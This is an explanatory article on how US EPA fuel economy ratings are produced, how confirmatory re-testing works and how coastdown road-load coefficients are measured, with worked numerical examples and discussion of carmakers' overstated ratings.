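# Self-reported fuel economy and EPA confirmatory testing in the United States, with lessons for AI evaluation results

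## How US fuel economy ratings are produced and who checks them

Nearly every new car and light truck on sale in the United States carries a window sticker showing its fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg) for city driving, highway driving and the two combined. Drivers tend to call these figures "EPA ratings", after the federal Environmental Protection Agency, which writes the test procedure. Manufacturers produce most of the figures by testing their own cars, and submit them to EPA. The agency confirms about 15% of the test results, according to its *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*.

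### The laboratory test

The test car is usually a pre-production prototype, as the official explainer *How Vehicles Are Tested* noted in 2013. Technicians put its drive wheels on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that resist the wheels roughly as the road and air would. The right resistance varies from car to car, and the manufacturer supplies the figure. Its engineers measure the car's road load (air drag, tyre rolling resistance and driveline friction) on a track beforehand, and the laboratory sets the rollers to match.

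A driver then sits in the stationary car and follows a second-by-second speed schedule on a screen. A hose on the tailpipe collects the exhaust, instruments measure the carbon in it, and testers calculate the fuel burned from that measurement. Fuel economy and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions can be converted into each other using the federal factor of 8,887 grams of CO2 per gallon of gasoline, so a car that emits 254 grams a mile gets about 35 mpg.

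There are five of these schedules, or driving cycles. EPA describes them on its testing page and, at more length, in *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, where it justifies the paperwork it asks of carmakers.

| Cycle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| City (Federal Test Procedure, FTP) | 68–86°F; the engine starts cold after 12 to 36 hours switched off |
| Highway (HFET) | 68–86°F; the engine is already warm |
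| High speed (US06) | faster driving and harder acceleration |
| Hot (SC03) | 95°F, with air conditioning on |
| Cold (cold FTP) | 20°F, with heater and defroster on |

A manufacturer tests only some versions of its cars. It groups versions that share a basic engine, transmission class and weight class, and within each group it must test the version it expects to sell most. It then averages the groups' results, weighted by projected sales, to get one set of figures for the model. The eCFR's *Fuel Economy and Greenhouse Gas Exhaust Emissions of Motor Vehicles*, the regulation in force, also lets the company reuse results from an earlier vehicle if it expects the new one to do at least as well, or take values from a formula that EPA has approved. These rules save a great deal of testing, but they also mean that one wrong number can affect the figures for versions and model years that nobody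 tested.

### From test result to label value

Cars burn more fuel on real roads than in the city and highway tests, which are gentle and leave the air conditioning off. The label therefore needs a correction. The manufacturer can run all five cycles and combine them. Or, if the model qualifies, it can run only the first two and apply equations that EPA fitted to older five-cycle data:

label city mpg = 1 / (0.004091 + 1.1601 / city test mpg)

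label highway mpg = 1 / (0.003191 + 1.2945 / highway test mpg)

These equations are easier to understand in terms of fuel consumption. The city equation raises the car's fuel consumption in the test by 16%, then adds a flat 0.41 gallons per 100 miles. The highway equation raises it by 29% and adds 0.32 gallons per 100 miles.

Take an imaginary gasoline sedan that gets 35 mpg in the city test and 50 in the highway test. The equations turn these into 26.9 and 34.4, which go on the sticker as 27 and 34. The combined figure assumes 55% city and 45% highway driving, and it averages gallons per mile, not miles per gallon (a harmonic average):

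combined mpg = 1 / (0.55 / 26.9 + 0.45 / 34.4) = 29.8

The sticker shows fuel economy rounded to a whole number, so a small error can change a car's rating by 1 mpg. A car at 29.4 mpg is rated 29, and an improvement of a few tenths in the laboratory is enough to raise the rating to 30.

Manufacturers may also lower a label value voluntarily if they think the calculation flatters the car. They have no matching freedom to raise one.

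### The certificate, the label and "self-certification"

Two sets of paperwork now go to EPA, and they are easy to confuse.

The first is for the certificate of conformity, the approval that a group of vehicles needs before anyone can sell it. A certificate mainly concerns pollution and covers a "test group" of vehicles with similar engines and emission controls. The manufacturer submits an application describing the vehicles and reporting its test results, and EPA staff review it and decide whether the group meets the standards. EPA's *Certification and Fuel Economy for Light-Duty Passenger Cars and Trucks* describes the procedure as nine steps in an online system, ending when the company receives the certificate in its inbox.

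The second is for the label. The manufacturer sends EPA its label values, with enough data to recalculate them, at least five working days before the model goes on sale. For each car it tested specifically for fuel economy, it also states that it followed the test procedures and that the car represents the version on sale, to the best of its knowledge. Under the eCFR text, the manufacturer normally "is not required to obtain Administrator approval of label values" before sale (the Administrator is the head of EPA). The company's figures become the official EPA estimates unless the agency finds a calculation error. If the correct values are lower, the manufacturer has 15 days to put new labels on the cars it has not yet sold. EPA can order a particular company to get approval first, and that company must then file 30 days ahead.

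People often call this system self-certification, but the term applies only loosely to the certificate, which EPA grants before sale and can refuse. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (2017), by He and Jin of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, calls the power to withhold a certificate a strong tool for negotiating with manufacturers. The Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (January 2026) describes the reporting as "voluntary" but adds that a company that declines to report gets no certificate and cannot sell its products in the country. However, EPA bases its decision mostly on the manufacturer's own data. The term fits the label values much better, since EPA usually doesn't approve them in advance.

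US vehicle safety standards rely more heavily on self-certification than fuel economy ratings do. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, and the government does not approve them before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some models after they go on sale and tests them.

### What the figures are used for

EPA's *Data on Cars used for Testing Fuel Economy* lists three other agencies that use the tests behind the sticker. The Department of Energy publishes the label values in an annual Fuel Economy Guide. The Internal Revenue Service collects the "gas guzzler" tax on cars with low fuel economy. The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, checks each manufacturer's fleet against the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards.

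CAFE uses the city and highway test results without the real-world correction applied to label values, so the imaginary sedan with a 30 mpg sticker counts as about 40 mpg towards its maker's fleet average. This difference explains much of the confusion in news coverage, where a fleet standard can sound far higher than the mileage of cars on sale. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which the agency's head signed in September 2026, rewrites the standards for model years 2022 to 2031. Regulators now expect an average of 34.9 mpg by 2031, down from an earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

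Starting with model year 2012, EPA also used the same test data for a greenhouse gas (GHG) standard, which it repealed in February 2026 with *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). EPA's proposal for the repeal left the rules for CAFE testing and fuel economy labels in place.

Manufacturers had several regulatory reasons to want a high fuel economy result. A better result moved a manufacturer's fleet closer to compliance with both the CAFE and GHG standards. If the fleet beat its GHG target, the company earned credits it could sell. A better result could also spare a sports sedan near the threshold from the gas guzzler tax. These reasons are weaker now than during the overstatement cases of the 2010s, because the GHG standard is gone and Congress cut the CAFE fine to zero in 2025.

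Automakers still have a sales motive to report high fuel economy. Besides mpg, the sticker shows an annual fuel cost and the money a buyer saves over five years compared with an average new car, both calculated from the combined mpg figure. EPA's regulation gives reference values for model year 2012: an average car at 22 mpg, 15,000 miles a year, and gasoline at $3.70 a gallon. With those values, the sticker on the 30-mpg sedan would show savings of $3,350. If the same car were labeled 33 mpg, the sticker would show $4,100.

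Overstated ratings hurt manufacturers that report accurately, because their cars look less efficient by comparison. Jim Blubaugh, an official in EPA's transportation office, says in a presentation on the compliance programme that the regulated industries expect and rely on EPA to protect what they spend on compliance.

### Why mpg misleads

Miles per gallon is a poor unit for judging how much an error matters. Drivers pay for gallons, and gallons go with the inverse of mpg. Consider two improvements of 5 mpg each:

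- From 15 to 20 mpg, consumption falls from 6.67 to 5.00 gallons per 100 miles, a saving of 1.67 gallons.
- From 35 to 40 mpg, it falls from 2.86 to 2.50, a saving of 0.36 gallons.

Over 15,000 miles, a driver who goes from 15 to 20 mpg saves 250 gallons, while one who goes from 35 to 40 mpg saves about 54. The same arithmetic applies to overstated ratings. A pickup rated at 20 mpg that really gets 15 burns nearly five times as much unexpected fuel as a hybrid rated at 40 that gets 35, although both ratings are 5 mpg too high.

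The current label, which dates from EPA and NHTSA's *Revisions and Additions to Motor Vehicle Fuel Economy Label* (2011), prints gallons per 100 miles (3.3 for the sedan) next to the mpg figures. People still quote the mpg figure instead, and most accounts of carmakers' incorrect ratings use it too.

### How much there is to check

In his presentation, which draws on EPA's compliance report for 2014–2017, Blubaugh counts about 600 certificates a year issued to 36 manufacturers of light-duty vehicles (cars, SUVs and pickups). For model year 2017, EPA found 599 test groups from 48 manufacturers, including very small producers and firms that convert cars to other fuels. Only 26 companies submitted labels for conventional and hybrid cars that year. The January 2026 Federal Register notice gives an estimate of 49 respondents, probably on the same wide basis as the 48, so the number of manufacturers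 seems to have barely changed. A newer count of certificates is harder to find because the latest report on EPA's *Compliance Activity Reports for Vehicles and Engines* is still the 2014–2017 one, published in April 2019.

EPA's checking operation is small. In the same paperwork justification, EPA estimated that its own work takes about 28 full-time staff, some contractors, and six dynamometer test cells, at a total cost of $11.7 million a year. The 2026 notice estimates that manufacturers spend $80 million a year on testing and reporting.

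EPA checks reported figures in three ways, and requires manufacturers to do some of the testing. In a confirmatory test, EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, usually repeats the dynamometer test on a vehicle that the manufacturer has already tested and must deliver. In a road-load audit, testers let a production car coast down from high speed on a track to check the resistance that its manufacturer reported for setting the dynamometer's rollers. In-use testing measures ordinary owners' cars in a laboratory, typically one to four years after sale.

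## EPA's confirmatory testing rule and the share of results it covers

The federal procedure for re-testing a car is in 40 CFR 600.008. The current text, in the eCFR's *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator*, includes an amendment of 18 February 2026, the month in which EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standard. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the section's heading also included "carbon-related exhaust emission data". EPA has since removed that phrase, but the procedure still applies to CO2 as well as fuel economy.

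### When EPA repeats the test

The rule lets EPA call in one or more test vehicles of its choice, run any of the five driving cycles, and test at the manufacturer's own site. In practice, EPA does all its confirmatory testing of cars and light trucks in Ann Arbor, according to *EPA's National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory Has Taken Steps to Mitigate* (2021), a report on the effects of the pandemic by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

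EPA compares its first result with the manufacturer's, or with the harmonic average of the manufacturer's results if it ran the test more than once. If the two are too far apart "in the Administrator's judgment", EPA runs the test again, up to four times in all. The rule sets no percentage threshold, so EPA staff decide case by case.

Suppose a manufacturer reports 40.0 mpg for a car in the city test, and EPA staff treat a gap of 3% or more as too wide.

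| EPA's results (mpg) | Comparison | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 39.6 | Agrees with the reported 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 38.2, then 38.4 | Both disagree with 40.0 but agree with each other | 38.3 (their harmonic average) |
| 38.2, then 39.8 | The second agrees with 40.0 | 39.8 |
| 38.2, 36.4, 42.0, 34.6 | No two results agree | None: EPA rejects the vehicle |

EPA's measurement replaces the manufacturer's even when the two agree. If a company inflates its results by 1%, it can expect to lose that 1% on the cars EPA tests and keep it on all the others. The procedure adds no penalty for the gap. In the second row, the drop from 40.0 to 38.3 in the laboratory would lower the city figure on the window sticker from 30 to 29.

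Rejection happens only if EPA's four results scatter. A car whose manufacturer consistently overstates its fuel economy therefore shouldn't be rejected, because two of EPA's tests will agree with each other and the lower figure will become official.

Two clauses of the rule can also apply to the same results and give different official figures. If EPA measured 38.2 and then 39.1, the second result would be within 3% of both the first and the manufacturer's 40.0. The official figure would be 39.1 under one clause and 38.6, the average of EPA's two tests, under the other. A later paragraph lets EPA settle this by using a single result or an average, whichever it judges more "reasonable and representative". In making that judgment, EPA also compares the car with similar ones where it can.

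### When the manufacturer repeats it

When EPA decides not to test a car, the manufacturer must run a confirmatory test in its own laboratory if the same version of the car has failed an emission standard before or if the original test showed high emissions. A suspiciously high mpg figure in the city or highway test doesn't automatically require a second test, but EPA can order one after reviewing the manufacturer's results. EPA can also ask for a repeat of the high-speed, hot or cold cycle if fuel economy was higher than expected.

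For these manufacturer-run tests, the rule sets a threshold of 3%. If the confirmatory result for the city or highway test differs from the original by at least that much, the company must test again. For the imaginary 40.0 mpg car, a second result of 38.8 would require another test, while 38.9 would not. If the third result differs from both earlier ones by 3% or more, the company must run a fourth test. It can skip any of these repeats by accepting the lowest result so far. A company may also ask EPA for a tighter threshold, which then applies to all its confirmatory tests.

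Three percent of 40 mpg is 1.2 mpg, which is enough to change a rating by a whole number. The same company runs both tests, usually with the same equipment, so a fault in the laboratory can distort both results equally.

### Results that nobody repeats

If neither EPA nor the manufacturer runs a confirmatory test, the submitted data "shall be accepted". This is how most results become official.

Even after accepting a company's results, EPA can demand more cars and more tests if it has reason to believe that the company didn't follow the procedures or used faulty equipment, or if the company's records are too poor to tell. If the original data turn out to be unrepresentative, EPA can recalculate the company's fleet average, and the company can ask for a hearing.

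EPA's strongest power in this section is to reject all the fuel economy data a manufacturer has submitted, including data on cars EPA never tested. It may do this if results from its laboratory and the manufacturer's match too poorly. The rejection lasts until someone finds the cause and the manufacturer shows that its data are valid. This makes each re-test more valuable, because a bad result on one car can put all the company's figures in doubt.

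### Fifteen percent of what?

EPA usually puts the share of results it checks at about 15%, but its documents disagree about what the 15% is a share of:

- EPA's page on fuel economy testing has "approximately 15% of all test results".
- EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates*, a page listing corrected labels, has "about 15% of vehicle models".
- EPA's paperwork justification has "10% to 15% of all the vehicle tests the manufacturers perform", and later the same percentage of all the vehicles they test for certification.
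- EPA's *2007 Progress Report* (2008), the first of its compliance reports, has 15% "of all test groups".

The share of results EPA checks depends on whether one counts tests, vehicles, models or test groups. For example, a manufacturer that sells 20 models from 10 test groups might run three tests on each of 40 vehicles, or 120 tests in total. If EPA calls in six of those vehicles, all different models from different test groups, and repeats two tests on each, it has checked 10% of the tests, 15% of the vehicles, 30% of the models and 60% of the test groups.

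In 2019 EPA completed 394 valid confirmatory tests on 123 cars and light trucks, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. If those were 10% to 15% of the manufacturers' tests, manufacturers ran between about 2,600 and 3,900. With around 600 test groups, the number for model year 2017, that is four to seven tests per group, which is plausible. The 123 vehicles came from at most about a fifth of the test groups, and from fewer if EPA took several vehicles from the same group. The 2019 figures therefore fit both the claim about tests and the claim about test groups. The claim about models is the hardest to assess, because "model" could mean anything from a nameplate to a particular combination of engine and transmission.

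One test can support many label values, some of them years later, so none of these percentages is a share of window stickers. When EPA re-tests a result, it in effect checks every label value based on it; otherwise, those values all depend on what the manufacturer reported.

### How EPA chooses

EPA selects vehicles for confirmatory testing after manufacturers submit their results. Its certification staff are notified when a new result arrives in the online system, review the result, and decide whether to call in the vehicle. This order matters because the manufacturer has to commit to a number before it knows whether EPA will check it.

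EPA chooses some vehicles for confirmatory testing at random and targets others. A second audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), found that EPA staff record risk factors when they choose vehicles, such as new technology or earlier problems with a test group. The audit described the risk assessment as informal and based on professional judgment, and recommended a formal one. EPA also uses information from consumer groups, the car industry and the government's fuel economy website to find models worth further testing.

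Targeted and random selection partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Targeting uses limited laboratory time on the cars that staff expect to have problems, but staff can be wrong about which cars those are. Before Volkswagen's diesel cheating came to light in 2015, EPA gave diesel cars no extra scrutiny because they were such a small part of the market. With random selection, cars that nobody suspects may still be tested.

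EPA's descriptions of the mix of random and targeted selection don't give the proportions, which makes the results hard to generalise. If staff are good at spotting suspicious cars, the cars they test will fail more often than the fleet as a whole, and we can't correct for this without knowing how many they picked at random.

### Test counts and failures

The first two compliance reports give the most detail. The figures below combine the 2007 report with EPA's *2008 Progress Report* (2010) and show how many confirmatory tests cars and light trucks failed.

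| Test | Model year 2007 | Model year 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| City | 53 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| Highway | 2 (1%) | 0 (0%) |
| High speed (US06) | 14 (11%) | 6 (5%) |
| Evaporative emissions (fuel vapour) | 2 (7%) | 3 (8%) |

A "failure" here means that the car exceeded a pollution limit, not that EPA's mpg figure differed from the manufacturer's. The highway row shows that almost every car met the pollution limits in that test, but these reports don't show how many had an overstated highway mpg. The published failure rates are therefore nearly useless for assessing fuel economy figures, though they do show that re-tests find real faults.

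Many of the failures were also less serious than they sound. A manufacturer gets one retest after a failure, and in many cases the car passes and the new result becomes official. Sometimes the test car has a defect that production cars won't have, and the company fixes it and tries again. The remaining failures reflect engineering problems and usually lead the company to recalibrate every car it builds in that test group. EPA reported eight failures that led to recalibration for 2007 and listed three for 2008: a Land Rover, a group of Dodge Ram pickups and a Koenigsegg supercar.

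For 2007, the report's text gives 26 failed tests, but the counts in its chart add up to 71. EPA doesn't reconcile the two. Retests could account for part of the difference, since the 2008 report states that its failure counts include them. The total number of tests is also higher than expected. EPA had 427 test groups that year, and 15% of them would be about 64, but the chart shows 301 city tests, or nearly five for each of those 64 groups. Retests and multiple vehicles per group probably explain some of this. Manufacturers may also have run some of the tests, since EPA's definition of confirmatory testing includes their tests as well as its own.

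The charts contain a total of 718 tests for model year 2007 and 724 for 2008, compared with 394 in calendar year 2019. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2019 count leaves out invalid tests and has no data for January, when the agency had no funding. But the number of tests seems to have fallen sharply while the number of test groups rose, and EPA kept quoting about 15% throughout. That suggests the 15% is a rule of thumb that EPA doesn't recalculate each year.

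EPA also leaves out some driving cycles. In 2007 its confirmatory programme repeated the city, highway and high-speed tests, but not the hot and cold tests, which only manufacturers ran. From model year 2008 the hot and cold tests counted towards the new five-cycle labels. The rule lets EPA repeat either test whenever it wants.

### The laboratory's capacity

EPA's compliance reports stop at model year 2017, so the most recent counts are the inspector general's for 2019 and 2020, which show how quickly coverage can drop.

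| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Target for confirmatory testing | 150 vehicles | 150 vehicles |
| Vehicles EPA tested | 146 | 43 |
| Vehicles with valid results | 123 | 42 |
| Valid tests | 394 | 133 |

EPA's laboratory closed in March 2020 because of the pandemic and began to reopen in September. Confirmatory testing was the first vehicle testing EPA restarted, but at the end of the year vehicle testing was still at about 60% of capacity. If manufacturers had about 600 test groups that year too, EPA tested vehicles from at most 7% of them. Car sales continued, and the rule required EPA to accept the manufacturers' results it couldn't check.

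Information about the laboratory since then is patchy, and it's unclear how many cars it now tests. It had 425 employees in 2017, when a budget proposal threatened it with closure (Associated Press, 2017). Some union members have left because of federal budget cuts, according to a local union official in *AFGE union workers at Ann Arbor's EPA lab face continuing challenges* (2025), a report by the local public radio station WEMU. The station linked the departures to a loss of air quality monitoring capability at the laboratory, which isn't necessarily a loss of confirmatory testing. The laboratory was still operating in April 2026, when EPA's Deputy Administrator toured it.

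Anyone who wants a newer count could try to build one from the certification test results that EPA posts for cars and light trucks from model year 2014 onward.

### What a repeat test cannot detect

A confirmatory test is good at catching problems inside the manufacturer's laboratory. If the company's instruments drift, its driver follows the speed schedule badly, or it reports only a lucky run, EPA's result should differ. One of EPA's stated aims is to make sure that its own laboratory and the manufacturer's "are correlated".

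However, both laboratories use some of the same inputs. The most important are the road load coefficients, which the manufacturer measured on a track. EPA's paperwork justification lists "weight and road load forces, required for testing" among the vehicle specifications that manufacturers submit.

In an ordinary confirmatory test, EPA's technicians probably put the manufacturer's reported coefficients into their own dynamometer, although this wording doesn't quite confirm it. The rule on confirmatory tests has no step in which EPA measures road load for itself. In an audit of 2014 Mini Coopers, EPA found that one model had much higher road loads than BMW had reported. EPA's page of label corrections says that EPA and BMW then tested the cars again "using the road-loads determined in the production vehicle audit", and the label values came down. EPA would have had little reason to specify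 the source of these road loads if it normally used its own.

If the imaginary car's manufacturer reports too low a road load, both its own test and EPA's will use the wrong roller setting. The car would get 37.5 mpg in the city test with the right setting, but the manufacturer gets 40.0 and EPA gets 39.8 with the reported one. Because the gap is only half a percent, EPA finds no disparity and 39.8 becomes the official figure. The sticker then shows 30 mpg for city driving instead of 29.

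More testing of the same kind would not catch the error. Repeating the test would only make the wrong result more precise, and if EPA raised its sampling rate from 15% to 100%, it would still miss the error on every car.

EPA and the manufacturer also test the same vehicle, usually a pre-production car, so the result can't show whether the cars that customers buy have the same tyres, weight or friction. EPA can get around this by asking for production vehicles. Byron Bunker, who ran EPA's compliance division, reminded manufacturers of that option in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), a letter he sent a week after the agency accused Volkswagen of cheating.

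The letter was mainly about the driving cycles, which are public. Volkswagen had written software that recognised the standard cycles EPA relied on and turned the emission controls fully on for them. Bunker warned that EPA might now add other kinds of driving to its confirmatory tests, including tests of fuel economy vehicles. This is a sensible defence against software that recognises a test, but an unfamiliar cycle run on the same rollers with the same road-load setting is no better than a standard one at detecting a false road load. To detect that, EPA itself has to measure the car's resistance on a track.

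## Coastdown tests and road-load coefficients

Manufacturers normally measure road load with a coastdown test. A driver takes the car up to highway speed on a track and puts it in neutral, and instruments record how quickly it slows. Greater resistance slows the car faster. The federal procedure in 40 CFR part 1066, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 40*, is only a few paragraphs long for cars because most of the detail is in two standards from the engineering society SAE International, J1263 and J2263.

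### On the track

Before the measured runs, the crew drives the car until its tyres, bearings and transmission oil are warm, because all three create more drag when cold. The driver then accelerates past 71.5 mph, shifts into neutral and lets the car roll until it slows below 9.3 mph. The crew repeats the run in the opposite direction, then does several more pairs of runs.

Running the test in both directions cancels most of the effect of slope and wind. On an imperceptible slope of 0.1%, gravity pulls a 3,500-pound car downhill with a force of 3.5 pounds, which helps the car in one direction and hinders it equally in the other. Wind cancels less completely because air drag grows with the square of airspeed. A typical sedan at 60 mph meets about 58 pounds of air drag in still air. A 5 mph headwind raises this to 68 pounds and a 5 mph tailwind lowers it to 49, so the average of the two runs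 is still about half a pound too high.

The older standard, J1263, relied on average wind readings, sometimes from instruments several kilometres away. *SAE J2263* introduced an anemometer mounted on the car, which measures the airflow directly in front of the car throughout the run. J1263 remained an alternative for days with little wind.

### From speed to force

The calculation starts from Newton's second law:

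F = m × (speed lost / time taken)

Road load slows the spinning wheels and gears as well as the vehicle itself, so testers add an allowance to the vehicle's mass. For vehicles above 14,000 pounds, one of the calculations in the federal rule adds 56.7 kg per tyre. For an ordinary car, a reasonable allowance is 3% of its weight.

Testers then divide the run into speed intervals, work out the average force in each, and fit a curve through the results:

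F = A + Bv + Cv²

Here v is the speed in mph, F is the force in pounds, and A, B and C are the road-load coefficients. Regulatory testing has historically used 10 mph intervals, according to Moskalik (2020), *Using Transmission Data to Isolate Individual Losses in Coastdown Road Load Coefficients*, a paper from EPA's laboratory. Between 10 and 70 mph, these intervals give six points for the curve.

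EPA publishes the coefficients of real test cars in its yearly data files. For a worked example, Moskalik's averages from 1,169 tests of model year 2019 vehicles are enough to give realistic coefficients to the imaginary sedan that gets 35 mpg in the city test and 50 in the highway test. Suppose it weighs 3,500 pounds and has average tyres, 5 pounds of driveline drag, a drag coefficient of 0.28 and a frontal area of 2.2 square metres. Its road load is then:

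F = 35 + 0.21v + 0.016v²

| Source of resistance (pounds) | 30 mph | 50 mph | 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres | 36.3 | 40.5 | 42.6 |
| Driveline | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Air | 14.4 | 40.0 | 57.6 |
| Total | 55.7 | 85.5 | 105.2 |

Coasting in neutral, this car loses about 0.64 mph per second at 60 mph and takes 15.6 seconds to slow from 65 to 55 mph. If its road load were 10% lower, it would take 17.4 seconds. A dispute over a car's fuel economy rating can therefore depend on a difference of a second or two in coastdown time.

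A full run takes the sedan about two and a half minutes and a mile and a half of level road. Some test tracks are shorter, so J2263 lets testers split a run into a high-speed part and a low-speed part.

The last step is to correct the result to reference conditions of 20°C (68°F), 98.21 kPa, no wind, and a dry, level road. Air at 10°C is about 3.5% denser than at 20°C, which would add 2 pounds to the sedan's air drag at 60 mph. Tyres also roll less easily in the cold. Without the correction, testing in a hot place would give a manufacturer better figures than testing in a cold one.

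### Setting the dynamometer

A car on a dynamometer still meets some of its road load, from drag in the driveline and the flexing of its driven tyres. But there is no oncoming air, and on a two-wheel dynamometer the other two tyres don't turn, so the dynamometer has to supply the rest of the load.

The laboratory lets the car coast down on the rollers and adjusts the rollers until the total resistance matches the figure from the track. Engineers call the track coefficients the "target" coefficients and the roller coefficients the "set" coefficients. If the sedan's driven tyres account for half its tyre drag, the car provides about 26 of the 105 pounds of resistance at 60 mph and the rollers provide the other 79.

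This procedure corrects for differences between laboratories. If one dynamometer grips the tyres harder than another, the technicians measure more drag from the car itself and reduce the rollers' resistance to compensate. But they always adjust towards the manufacturer's target. If that target is 10% too low, they will match it just as closely, and the rollers will supply 68 pounds of force instead of 79.

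EPA's published data also contain some mistakes. Before analysing the 2019 files, Moskalik had to remove vehicles whose set coefficients were plainly wrong, such as those of the wrong magnitude or identical to the target coefficients. These may be clerical errors that had no effect on the tests.

### What A, B and C stand for

Each coefficient roughly matches a physical loss. Tyre resistance changes little with speed, so it mostly goes into A. The federal dynamometer rule, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, defines A as the vehicle's "frictional load". Some engineers attribute B, the term that rises in proportion to speed, to rotating parts. Air drag rises with the square of speed, so it goes into C.

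The match is good for the imaginary sedan only because its coefficients come from separate estimates of each loss. In real cars, automatic transmissions spoil it. Moskalik's laboratory measured the drag of five transmissions in neutral and fitted the same kind of curve to each:

- The eight-speed automatic in a 2018 Toyota Camry had a drag of −0.77 + 0.206v − 0.0024v².
- The continuously variable transmission in a 2016 Honda Civic had a drag of 23.0 − 0.577v + 0.0060v².

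Both transmission curves have a v² term, even though a transmission has no air drag, because many automatic transmissions keep operating while the car coasts. The Honda's v² coefficient is more than a third as large as the sedan's entire C. Its transmission, for example, clamps harder at low speed, so the drag changes abruptly partway through the run and a smooth curve fits it badly. At 10 mph, the fitted curve differs from the measured drag by about 8 pounds.

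The curve fitting adds a second problem, because errors of a pound at a few speeds can double C. The total force hardly changes, since A and B shift to compensate. Moskalik took six points that lie exactly on the curve F = 0.01v² and drew two other curves that stay within 1 pound of all six. C is 0.0067 in one and 0.0133 in the other.

Comparing a single coefficient between two cars is therefore risky. In nine tests of different versions of the 2019 Honda Accord, the standard deviation of C was 22.5% of its average, though the cars had much the same body. When Moskalik used the regular pattern in transmission drag to separate it from air drag, the variation fell below 5%. Across about 150 groups of similar cars, it averaged 3.3%.

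Moskalik wanted to estimate how much fuel different technologies save, but the method might also help EPA choose cars to audit. It needs only the coefficients that manufacturers already report. If one version of a model had 15% less air drag than the others and no visible reason for it, EPA could audit that car. The method would be much less useful against a manufacturer that understated the road load of every version by the same percentage.

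### What a 10% error does to mpg

To convert road load into fuel economy, we need to know how much fuel each pound of resistance uses. NHTSA estimated that reducing tyre rolling resistance by 10% raises a vehicle's mpg by 1.3%. For a car that gets 25 mpg, this saves 0.051 gallons per 100 miles. Ten percent of the sedan's tyre drag is about 4 pounds, so if its tyres are typical, each pound of resistance adds about 0.013 gallons per 100 miles.

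Suppose the manufacturer reports all three coefficients 10% too low. For simplicity, the table below treats the city test as driving at 30 mph and the highway test as driving at 50 mph.

| | City | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Missing road load | 5.6 pounds | 8.6 pounds |
| Fuel "saved" per 100 miles | 0.07 gallons | 0.11 gallons |
| Laboratory result | 35.0 → 35.9 mpg (+2.6%) | 50.0 → 52.9 mpg (+5.9%) |
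| Window sticker | 27 → 27 mpg | 34 → 36 mpg |

The combined figure on the sticker rises from 30 to 31 mpg, and the city figure ends up just short of 28.

The highway result rises more than twice as much in percentage terms. Road load is higher at highway speed, so a 10% cut removes more pounds of force. The car also uses less fuel per mile on the highway, so each gallon saved is a larger share of the total. In the city test, much of the fuel goes to idling and accelerating after stops, which depend little on road load. Lower road load saves no fuel while the driver is braking, because the brakes absorb more energy.

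These estimates are probably too low. Overcoming one pound of resistance for 100 miles takes about 0.72 megajoules, and 0.013 gallons of gasoline contains about 1.6 megajoules, which implies that the car turns 46% of the extra fuel's energy into motion. Gasoline cars are less efficient than that, so they must burn more fuel for each pound of resistance. NHTSA's figure is also an average for tyres alone and doesn't separate city from highway driving. The difference between the two tests is more certain than the exact percentages.

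If a car's highway rating is overstated by a larger percentage than its city rating, an error in road load is a plausible cause, because an error in the engine's measured fuel consumption would tend to affect both ratings similarly.

### What the tester controls

A manufacturer that follows the written procedure still has many decisions to make, and the table quantifies some of them. The transmission figure is a measurement, the first row is a regulatory allowance, and the others are calculations for the imaginary sedan.

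| Choice | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Air temperature | For tests at 20°F, the rule lets manufacturers raise all three coefficients by 10% from their 68°F values |
| Warm-up | The transmission in a 2013 Nissan Altima had 1.4 pounds more drag at 60°C than at 85°C, or 2.5% of the sedan's road load at 30 mph |
| Wind of 5 mph along the track | About 10 pounds at 60 mph if every run has a tailwind or every run a headwind; under half a pound if the runs go both ways |
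| Track slope of 0.1% | 3.5 pounds in one direction; nothing if the runs go both ways |
| Tyres with 10% less rolling resistance | About 4 pounds, or 1.3% in mpg on NHTSA's estimate |

Tyres offer the most room for judgement. A worn tyre generally rolls more easily than a new one because it has less tread to flex, so a manufacturer can lower the road load by wearing the tyres down before the test. Breaking in the rest of the car has a similar effect, because bearings and gears lose some friction over the first few thousand miles. Both practices are reasonable up to a point, since customers' cars also wear in and testing a brand-new car would make the rating too pessimistic, but there is dispute over how much wear is representative.

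The rule also lets manufacturers replace the track test with any method equivalent to J2263, including "analytical modeling", if they use good engineering judgment. This saves a lot of work for a company that sells the same car with four wheel sizes and three body kits, because it can test one version and calculate the road load of the others. But an error in the model then affects every car it covers, as later happened at Ford.

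### How much the runs vary

Manufacturers reasonably object that coastdown results vary. *Coastdown Road Load Coefficients of Passenger Vehicles* (2021), a conference paper, describes the results as "hugely impacted" by temperature, air pressure and wind, even though testers work within standard limits.

For vehicles above 14,000 pounds, the federal rule requires at least 16 valid coastdown runs, eight in each direction. Testers must discard any run whose time is more than two standard deviations above or below the average for its direction. The rule's paragraphs on cars contain no such numbers and rely on the SAE standards.

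Suppose the road load measured in a single run has a standard deviation of 4%. The average of 16 runs then has a standard deviation of 1% and is as likely to be too high as too low. An honest tester would almost never get an average that is 10% too low by chance.

The tester's choice of runs matters more. If the tester averages only the eight runs with the lowest resistance out of 16, the measured road load will be about 3% too low, which would add about 0.8 mpg to the sedan's highway test result. Using only the lowest run would make the road load about 7% too low. In both cases, every number in the file would still come from a real run. US authorities accused Hyundai and Kia of choosing favourable results in this way, among other things.

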